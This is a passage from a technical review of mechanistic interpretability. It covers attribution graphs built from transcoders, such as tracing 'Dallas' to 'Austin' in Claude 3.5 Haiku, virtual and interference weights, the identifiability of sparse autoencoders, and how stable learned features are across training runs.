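Ameisen and colleagues first convert each target's inputs into shares, ignoring their signs. In the example, the three edges of 1.0, −0.6 and 0.3 become about 53, 32 and 16 per cent. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $N$ is the matrix of all shares, the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length is

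$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges. To check the influence scores, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. Influence is a decent guide to which features matter, but it doesn't show whether they promote or suppress their targets.

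Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops wherever it meets one. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the researchers traced 61 per cent of the influence on the answer "telephone" back to the words of the prompt with cross-layer transcoders, and 37 per cent with separate transcoders for each layer. In both cases, the rest began at error nodes. The problem is worse on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

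A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the model continues with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word, but only its first letter matters here. The researchers group such features by hand into a *supernode*. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the shares that members of the target group receive from the source group. Automatic clustering didn't produce all the groupings they needed, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

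### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

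The graph contained a supernode for Dallas that promoted one for Texas. Another supernode, for the word "capital", promoted a supernode of features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming supernodes both promoted features for saying "Austin", and both also promoted the answer directly. Besides this two-step route, the graph had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

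To test this in the real model, the researchers set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its original strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. Suppressing the Texas features in the original prompt and activating the California features made the model answer "Sacramento".

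Hanna and colleagues reproduced the result in the open model Gemma 2 2B, but they had to multiply the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin", originally the most likely answer, fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely at 0.30. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Changes this large also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

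Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed during an intervention, so a feature that receives a direct edge from the inhibited group is almost bound to weaken. The effects further along are more informative, especially the change in the answer, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important evidence. They chose their supernodes before measuring any effects, so they couldn't fit the groups to the outcome.

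The switch to Sacramento suggests that the model has a variable for the state containing the city, with Texas and California among its values. The graph has a group of features for Texas, and a second graph has one for California, but the first graph has no component for the variable itself. The analyst recognised that the two groups play the same role and swapped them by hand. Interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another, can test for a variable without first finding features for each of its values.

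The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts, the published diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does. One common reason for failure is that the graph shows what information attention moved but not why the attention heads attended to those positions.

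### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph applies to only one prompt, because its attention weights, normalisation factors and errors come from a single run. It leaves out every feature that was inactive on that run, even if the answer depended on something keeping that feature off. Hanna and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for several prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

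One ingredient of an edge is the same on every prompt. When a source acts on a target at the same position without passing through attention, its weight, apart from normalisation, is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the layers to which the source writes before the target reads. This is a *virtual weight*. It isn't stored anywhere in the model, but the analyst can calculate it from the transcoder alone. A table of all virtual weights would be a kind of wiring diagram. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that such a diagram was mostly readable once they restricted it to features active on addition problems. Features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 had positive weights to features for sums ending in 5, for instance.

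Without that restriction, many of the largest virtual weights connect unrelated features. Because superposition makes directions overlap, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. *Interference weights* are weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is active:

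$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is zero for two features that never occur together, however large their virtual weight. It also misses features that switch others off, because a successful suppressor is rarely active at the same time as its target.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used this measure to distinguish features that look alike. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active on the same token. Their labels would have been nearly the same, but inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The later features with the highest TWERA explained the difference. For the feature that changed the answer, these were features for naming colours, and for the other, they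 were features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Inhibiting this second feature did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

They then gave a language model ten groups of similar features and asked it to guess which feature in each group would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the list of later features improved the score to 0.381. Ten groups provide only weak evidence, but the first score is close to chance, which suggests that the texts that activate a feature reveal little about its effect on a given prompt.

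Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer to find out how common interference weights are. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, then classified these weights using two measures.

A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much its removal would change the model's output probabilities:

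$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token on text $x$, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its output probability $p$. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001. It contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.0002$. A weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.105$, about 500 times as much. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is negative if the model predicts better without the weight.

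The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest weight from "IN" directly to an output score promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh its effect. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" down the list and put "E" second.

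Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 per cent of the weights across the whole model while raising prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 nats. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range.

That didn't make the wiring diagram readable. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, the researchers estimate that even this tiny model would have tens of millions to explain. Many of them help very little, and a less demanding standard of explanation would require far fewer. The researchers don't think a better way of ranking the weights would solve the problem. The number of important connections can depend on which components are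 used to describe the model, so they recommend looking for better components.

### Different components, different graphs

An attribution graph inherits whatever arbitrariness its features have. For example, suppose an MLP layer's output is the vector $(1.2, 1.6)$. One transcoder might write it as a single feature of strength 2.0 in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, while another might use two features, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, along the two axes. Let the target's input direction be $(0.5, -0.25)$. The first transcoder gives one edge:

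$$2.0 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.25) = 0.2$$

The second gives two edges, $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ and $1.6 \times (-0.25) = -0.4$. Both graphs total $0.2$, but the first has a single weak source and the second has a strong source partly offset by a suppressor. Intervening on the direct edges can't settle which graph is right, because removing any one of the three features changes the target's score by exactly the amount on its edge.

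Real dictionaries have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features in larger dictionaries tended to cover fewer. Graphs from a small and a large transcoder will therefore divide the same step differently, and retraining with a new random seed can also change the features.

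Attribution does not require a trained dictionary. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces a prediction through the model's own attention heads and MLP layers with a method called UNPACK, which needs one ordinary run and no interventions. UNPACK relies on attention and the MLP both computing something of the form $\phi(S)\,U$, where the scores $S$ determine how much weight each vector in $U$ receives. Attention has one such vector for each position, and an MLP layer has one for each neuron.

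UNPACK starts with how much each component added to the score of the predicted token. It divides this credit among the positions or neurons that supplied it, then among the earlier components that produced their selection scores. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the words of the prompt. In attention, it can trace credit through queries, keys and values, whereas Anthropic's graphs take the attention weights as given.

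Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Earlier researchers had used interventions to map the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small. They found that the model detects the second "Bob" and suppresses that name. UNPACK recovered the three main connections between groups of heads described in the earlier work. It also assigned the first "Bob" 22 per cent of the credit for promoting the answer "Bob", but the second only 7 per cent. In control sentences without a repeated name, the name in the position of the second "Bob" received 24 per cent of the credit for promoting itself as the answer.

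The model's design fixes the heads and layers, so a second analyst would start with the same parts, but she would still have to choose a rule for dividing the credit. Across six versions of the rule, "Alice" received the most credit on between 1 and 97 per cent of prompts. Much of this gap came from versions that followed only the keys, or that gave a lot of credit to the marker at the start of the text. When Chen and colleagues ignored that marker, the three versions that followed queries, keys and values all reached 98 or 99 per cent. They tested only this task, where they already knew the circuit. The method also gives credit to whole heads and layers, which may carry several variables, so it can't determine which variable the credit belongs to.

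## What it means for a component to be identifiable

Two attribution graphs of the same computation can differ because they are built from different features. Before trusting either graph, we need to know whether the data and training method determine a single set of features. This involves three claims: that two training runs learn the same dictionary; that they give each activation the same sparse code, with the same features active at the same strengths; and that the features match the concepts that generated the activations. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others.

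### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) defines a representation as statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same result, and structurally identifiable if the result also matches a hidden ground truth. In both cases, results count as the same if they differ only by an allowed class of changes. For models such as GPT, perfect training on unlimited data would produce the same vectors just before the output layer every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. Because a linear transformation can mix every direction with every other, identifying individual components requires a stricter standard that allows only changes of order and sign.

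Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define near-identifiability in this stricter sense. Two sparse autoencoders train independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. Let $f$ and $f'$ be their encoders, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries, with one atom per column. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if

$$\lVert D - D'\,\Pi^\top \rVert \le \epsilon_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z$$

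for almost every activation $x$. Here $\Pi$ is a signed permutation, a matrix that only reorders the atoms and flips their signs, and the same $\Pi$ must work for the dictionary and for all the codes. The definition sets no upper limit on the two errors, so a claim of near-identifiability is informative only if it includes their size.

The definition covers only a list of atoms, so even if the Texas and California features reappeared in every run, that would not show that they are values of one variable.

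If two runs each lie within $\epsilon$ of the true concepts, they lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Runs that differ by more than that can't both be right, so agreement is necessary for truth. But when a dictionary has more atoms than there are concepts, agreement on the whole dictionary is necessary only if the whole dictionary is supposed to be true. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated data from 80 known directions and trained dictionaries of 160 atoms on it. They paired up the directions and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.95 between the dictionaries and the true directions, but only 0.77 between the dictionaries themselves. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the spare capacity, because several atoms can match the same true direction about equally well.

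Agreement between runs is never sufficient, because all runs can share the same bias. Suppose a model adds a direction for "animal" at every animal word and, at right angles to it, a direction for "dog" at dog words, each with strength 1. With one atom for each direction, the L1 penalty on a dog word is 2. With a single atom along the sum of the two directions, it is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Well-trained runs will therefore learn the combined atom, and their "animal" feature will be inactive on dogs, which is the absorption described earlier. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that, at an optimum of the L1 loss, any two features are each sometimes active without the other. If the model's own concepts form a hierarchy, as "animal" and "dog" do here, all the runs can agree with each other and differ from the model.

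### One dictionary, two codes

Even if two runs learn exactly the same dictionary, they may use it differently. Take the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ again, this time with the activation $(1.6, 0.8)$:

$$1.6\, d_1 + 0.8\, d_2 \;=\; (1.6,\, 0.8) \;=\; 1\, d_1 + 1\, d_3$$

Both codes are exact, and both have two active features. For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$, one run's encoder might give $d_1$ and $d_2$ the strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the other's might give $d_1$ and $d_3$ the strengths $x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$ and $1.25\,x_2$. As long as these strengths are positive, both encoders reconstruct every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose strengths add up to 2.0 instead of 2.4, but a TopK autoencoder has no such penalty. Even with an L1 penalty, this preference would not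 be evidence that the model uses $d_3$.

Two analysts who use the same dictionary but different codes would report different effects for the same feature on the same token. The feature for $d_1$ is active in both codes, but removing it leaves $(0, 0.8)$ with the first code and $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the second. In an attribution graph, its edges would be 1.6 times as large with the first code as with the second.

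Nelson and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem. It states that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active features, another encoder reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features on a nonzero share of the data. They prove this by constructing such a dictionary. Its first $k$ atoms point along the coordinate axes, and two more lie at a slant in the plane spanned by the last two of those atoms. The part of a reconstruction in that plane can be expressed with either the two axis atoms or the two slanted ones, and at least one of these options differs from what the original encoder did.

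The theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but not that trained dictionaries have this flaw. The dictionary used in the proof could describe very little of a real model's activations, because all its atoms lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions.

### When a known dictionary allows only one code

The two codes in the example differ by $(0.6, 0.8, -1)$, which the dictionary maps to the zero vector. The dictionary does the same to the difference between any two exact codes for the same activation. If each code has $k$ active features, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The *spark condition* requires every set of $2k$ atoms to be linearly independent. When it holds, the dictionary cannot map a nonzero difference of this kind to zero, so an activation has at most one exact code with $k$ features. Three atoms in a plane violate the condition for $k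 = 2$ but satisfy it for $k = 1$, since no two of them lie on the same line.

*Mutual coherence* is easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two atoms,

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|$$

which is 0.8 in the example. Codes are unique if $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, but this guarantee is too weak for dictionaries of a realistic size. Among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.032. Coherence can then guarantee unique codes for at most 15 active features, and Nelson and colleagues use 40.

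The *restricted isometry property* considers whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. It requires

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert D z \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries and some $\delta$ below 1. The dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector, including the difference between any two codes. Codes that are far apart then produce activations that are clearly apart, so a small reconstruction error causes only a small error in the code. The difference in the example has a squared length of 2 and ends up at 0, so the property fails.

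Random directions satisfy the property with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds some multiple of $k \log(K/k)$, where $K$ is the number of atoms. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a method that searches for the sparsest code needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout of the kind Garg and colleagues analysed needs about 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions lies in between, so its activations could determine the concepts uniquely even where a linear probe can't read them reliably.

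Trained dictionaries aren't random, however, and nobody can check the property for them directly. With 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$, there are more than $10^{169}$ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore relax the condition. Their *approximate restricted isometry property* takes two activations from the data, combines their sets of active features into one set $S$, and requires the inequality only for vectors that use the atoms in $S$. They measure how far a set is from the ideal by

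$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i} (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in $S$. Atoms at right angles to each other have eigenvalues of 1 and a score of 0. The three atoms in the example have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2 and a score of 0.67, and the eigenvalue of 0 reveals that some combination of them vanishes. The relaxed condition is measurable, but any guarantee based on it holds only for data like the data that the analyst used. A new combination of features could still have two codes.

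### When the data determine the dictionary

In practice, the analyst has to learn the dictionary as well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which any algorithm that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse codes recovers the original dictionary and codes, up to natural symmetries.

These guarantees can require an enormous amount of data. In the version that Song and colleagues adapted for TopK autoencoders, $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ suitable codes are enough. For a small simulation with $K=16$ atoms and $k=3$ active features, that is about 940,000 codes. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 samples, and TopK matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The bound is therefore very conservative. For 4,096 atoms and 40 active features,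 the formula gives more than $10^{194}$ codes, so the guarantee shows that a unique solution is possible in principle but is of little use for judging a real dataset.

Identifiability depends more on which features occur together than on the amount of data. If every text that mentions Alice also mentions Paris, with varying strengths, the activations fill a plane, and almost any two directions in that plane describe them equally well. The data must therefore separate the two features, which Nelson and colleagues state as a *richness* condition. For each atom, there must be two activations that share only that atom. For each pair of atoms, there must also be two activations that share no active features, one containing the first atom and the other containing the second. A further condition, *diversity*, requires the strengths of features that are active together to vary freely enough to fill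 a region of $k$ dimensions. Nelson and colleagues strengthened this condition after a check of their proof in the proof assistant Lean showed that the original version was too weak.

Under these conditions, the approximate restricted isometry property and a small enough reconstruction error, they proved that two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. The proof treats each set of active features as a flat patch that covers part of the data. If both runs reconstruct the data well, each patch from one run must lie close to a patch from the other. Two patches that share one atom meet in a line along that atom, so matching the patches also matches these lines and therefore the individual atoms.

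Current autoencoders are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For activations of length one and 40 active features, meeting them requires an error below about 0.007 on every activation. The most accurate autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model has a typical error of nearly 0.4. The theorem is a guide to what should help, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps in a real model.

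### An autoencoder designed for agreement

Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles that keep ordinary autoencoders from meeting such conditions, and change the TopK design to address each one.

The most basic obstacle is opposed atoms. TopK allows only positive strengths, so a dictionary that must describe both a concept and its opposite often contains an atom and a near-negative of it. These two atoms have nearly the maximum coherence and take up two places in the dictionary where one would do. AbsTopK remedies this by keeping the $k$ strengths with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative.

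Ill-conditioned dictionaries are another obstacle, because the usual loss does not discourage sets of atoms that nearly cancel out. Nelson and colleagues add $R(S)$ to the loss with a weight of 0.1. For each activation, $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest scores. These include features that were almost active, which are therefore the most likely to be confused with the active ones.

The remaining obstacle is the encoder, which computes all its scores in a single step and can't correct for overlaps between atoms. Suppose the true code of $(1.6, 0.8)$ is $1\,d_1 + 1\,d_3$, and the encoder scores each atom by its inner product with the activation. The scores are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.6. The encoder selects the right two atoms but makes both strengths 60 per cent too large, because each atom also receives credit for the other. The remedy is to repeat the step and take the previous answer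 into account:

$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big)$$

Here $S$ is a learned matrix, unrelated to the set $S$ above. If the matrix subtracts exactly the overlaps, the two strengths each start at 1.6, change to 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and then 1.08, and gradually approach 1. Nelson and colleagues use five steps.

They trained each version with several random seeds, using dictionaries of 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$. One dataset was synthetic, built from 4,096 random directions, and another consisted of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After matching the atoms of two runs, they computed the code overlap, the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

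| Version | Error, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK with the $R(S)$ penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

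On the synthetic data, the full set of changes gave almost perfect agreement. Part of that gain came from the design of the data, whose codes contain negative strengths that TopK can't represent. In the more informative AbsTopK row, the dictionaries matched each other at 0.935, but the codes overlapped by less than half. Nelson and colleagues then recomputed the codes for these dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that adds one atom at a time to reduce the remaining error. The overlap rose to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good enough for consistent codes, but the one-step encoder didn't find them.

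On Pythia, no version improved on TopK in both error and overlap by a clear margin. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 shared features out of 40 to 31, but also slightly increased the error. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap, although it helped in the classical algorithm. The five-step encoder had the lowest error, 11 per cent below TopK's, but also the lowest overlap. Its strengths still agreed better between runs than those of TopK. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty helped, and the version with it had the highest overlap, 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK.

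Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the good solutions that the new encoder could represent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to the dictionary instead. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which some concepts never occurred together, then tested them on those combinations. When they replaced the encoder with an algorithm that computes the code for each activation from scratch, the codes still differed from the true ones. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly. On Pythia, the classical algorithm gave less consistent codes than the trained encoders, which fits this view better than the synthetic results do. If the dictionary is the problem, a better encoder alone won't make codes trustworthy on new combinations, such as a person and a city that never appeared together in training.

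### Recovering the true concepts

All these experiments measure agreement between runs or use data with known answers. For a real model the answers are unknown, and an older result limits what we can learn from data alone. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to train networks to separate the factors behind a set of images, such as shape, size and position, without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The simplest case has two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. The mixtures $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent standard normals, so the data can't show which pair generated the images. Locatello and colleagues also trained more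 than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, they couldn't tell which models had separated the factors well.

A sparsity assumption can resolve this ambiguity. If only one of the two factors is ever non-zero at a time, all the data lie on two lines. One pair of coordinates describes each point with a single non-zero number, while the mixtures need two. Dictionary learning is therefore consistent with the impossibility result, but its success depends on the model's concepts being sparse.

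Concepts may have to be very sparse for a sparse autoencoder to recover them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders that use the same matrix for encoding and decoding. They proved that the best solution is unique and recovers the true concepts when the probability that a concept is active approaches zero and no two concept directions have a positive inner product. In that limit, an activation almost never contains more than one concept. Recovery can fail when more concepts are active. In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the optimal autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept appears weak and the second strongest appears absent. No other method could do better from this activation alone,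 because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions that mix the most concepts. This improved recovery in their experiments, but it can't restore information lost when concepts cancel out.

Training can also fail when the concepts are recoverable. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified loss that measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs each concept on its own. Some solutions bring this loss to zero without recovering a single true direction. Training can also get stuck before the loss reaches zero. Suppose two concepts lie along the axes, and one dictionary feature responds to both and outputs their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the second feature never activates. The loss is 1 instead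 of 0, but no small change to the encoder or the decoder alone reduces it, so training can stop there. Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which ties some of the learned features to directions that are already known. This improved recovery considerably by adding outside information of the kind that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary in general.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ true atoms, that the atoms satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property, and that all combinations occur. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of size $M$ can describe the activations with $K$ features each, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ features for some activations.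 For example, suppose one word for a tree by a sidewalk replaced "tree" and "sidewalk". Descriptions of scenes with both would be shorter, but describing a tree in a field would require the new word plus another that means "without the sidewalk". The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries with redundant atoms, which is consistent with the spare-capacity result of Song and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues also proved that a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common true atoms if it has the right number of active features. With a suitable adjustment, this holds even for hierarchies such as animals and dogs, so large enough dictionaries should contain both levels. Dorrell's seemingly contradictory result is for the L1 penalty, whereas Peng and colleagues fix the number of active features. One testable prediction of their theory is that many features in a small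 dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms reappeared at every size up to 131,072. This is better evidence than agreement between identical runs because changing the size could have exposed many artefacts, although it would not expose a bias that all the sizes share.

"True" could refer to the factors that generated the text or to the vectors that the model computes with. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, examine when the two coincide. They consider a network trained to predict labels, which depend on hidden variables through a limited number of linear combinations. After perfect training, if the network has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations, the part of its activations that affects the prediction is a linear function of the hidden variables. If the variables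 are also sparse and the combinations satisfy the spark condition, sparse coding can recover each variable. With fewer dimensions, the best network is generally non-linear in the variables, so a dictionary of fixed directions would be the wrong description, however closely the dictionaries from different runs agreed.

### Whether a useful decomposition has to be unique

Many researchers don't expect SAE features to be unique. They regard them as a practical way of dividing up activations, and two different divisions can both be useful. Song and colleagues discuss this objection and add that several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can coexist. They answer that a practical decomposition becomes more useful when its parts are stable, since analysts can then reuse labels and replicate each other's circuits.

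The tests of usefulness so far give the objection some support. Nelson and colleagues ran their four versions through SAEBench, a set of standard tasks for sparse autoencoders, and found no general advantage for more consistent codes. Plain TopK detected known concepts from a few features most accurately, at 0.909, although the others reached at least 0.906. It led more clearly on a task that requires removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.348 for the next best. That result may partly reflect the test itself, because the task involves switching features off by setting them to zero, and zero has a clearer meaning when strengths can't be negative, as in TopK.

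Whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. An analyst who uses a feature to detect spam or change a model's tone can measure how well it works, and finding a different feature in another run that works equally well doesn't undermine that result. Two different descriptions can be equivalent, like the two codes for $(1.6, 0.8)$, which reconstruct the same vector, so Nelson and colleagues go too far when they argue that two autoencoders that find different mechanisms can't both be correct. But neither code alone can support a claim about the parts. For example, a claim that the model stores Alice's city separately from Alice needs evidence that rules out a single atom for Alice-in-Paris.

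## How far features change from one training run to the next

To test how repeatable features are, researchers train the same autoencoder several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed that determines its initial weights. If features were fully repeatable, every feature from one run would have a counterpart in the others. The published shares of features with a counterpart range from under 2 per cent to more than 80 per cent. This spread comes partly from how researchers define a counterpart and partly from how they train the autoencoders.

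### Matching the features of two runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match features across two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions. *Best match* pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, even if that feature is already paired. *One-to-one matching* uses each feature only once and maximizes the total similarity. With either rule, most studies count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7.

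Suppose feature A1 in one run has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to features B1 and B2 in another, and feature A2 has similarities of 0.75 and 0.1 to the same two features. Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both have a counterpart. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because the total similarity is 1.0, compared with 0.95 for the opposite pairing. A2 then has no real counterpart, because its similarity to B2 is only 0.1.

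Such conflicts are rare in trained dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules select nearly the same features. Comparing encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors can change the result much more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the two kinds of vector separately and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart, with similarities above 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and applied both this test and a looser one to them. Forty-eight per cent of features had a counterpart by best match between decoder vectors, but only 1.7 per cent passed Paulo and Belrose's test.

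Song and colleagues use no threshold and report the average similarity of one-to-one pairs. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, so all would pass the usual threshold. It could also mean that half the pairs are identical and the other half have a similarity of 0.6, so half would fail.

### How many features return

The table compares results for language models, including those of Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

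| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder above 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder above 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | best match of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
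| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | best match of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder above 0.7 | under 2% |

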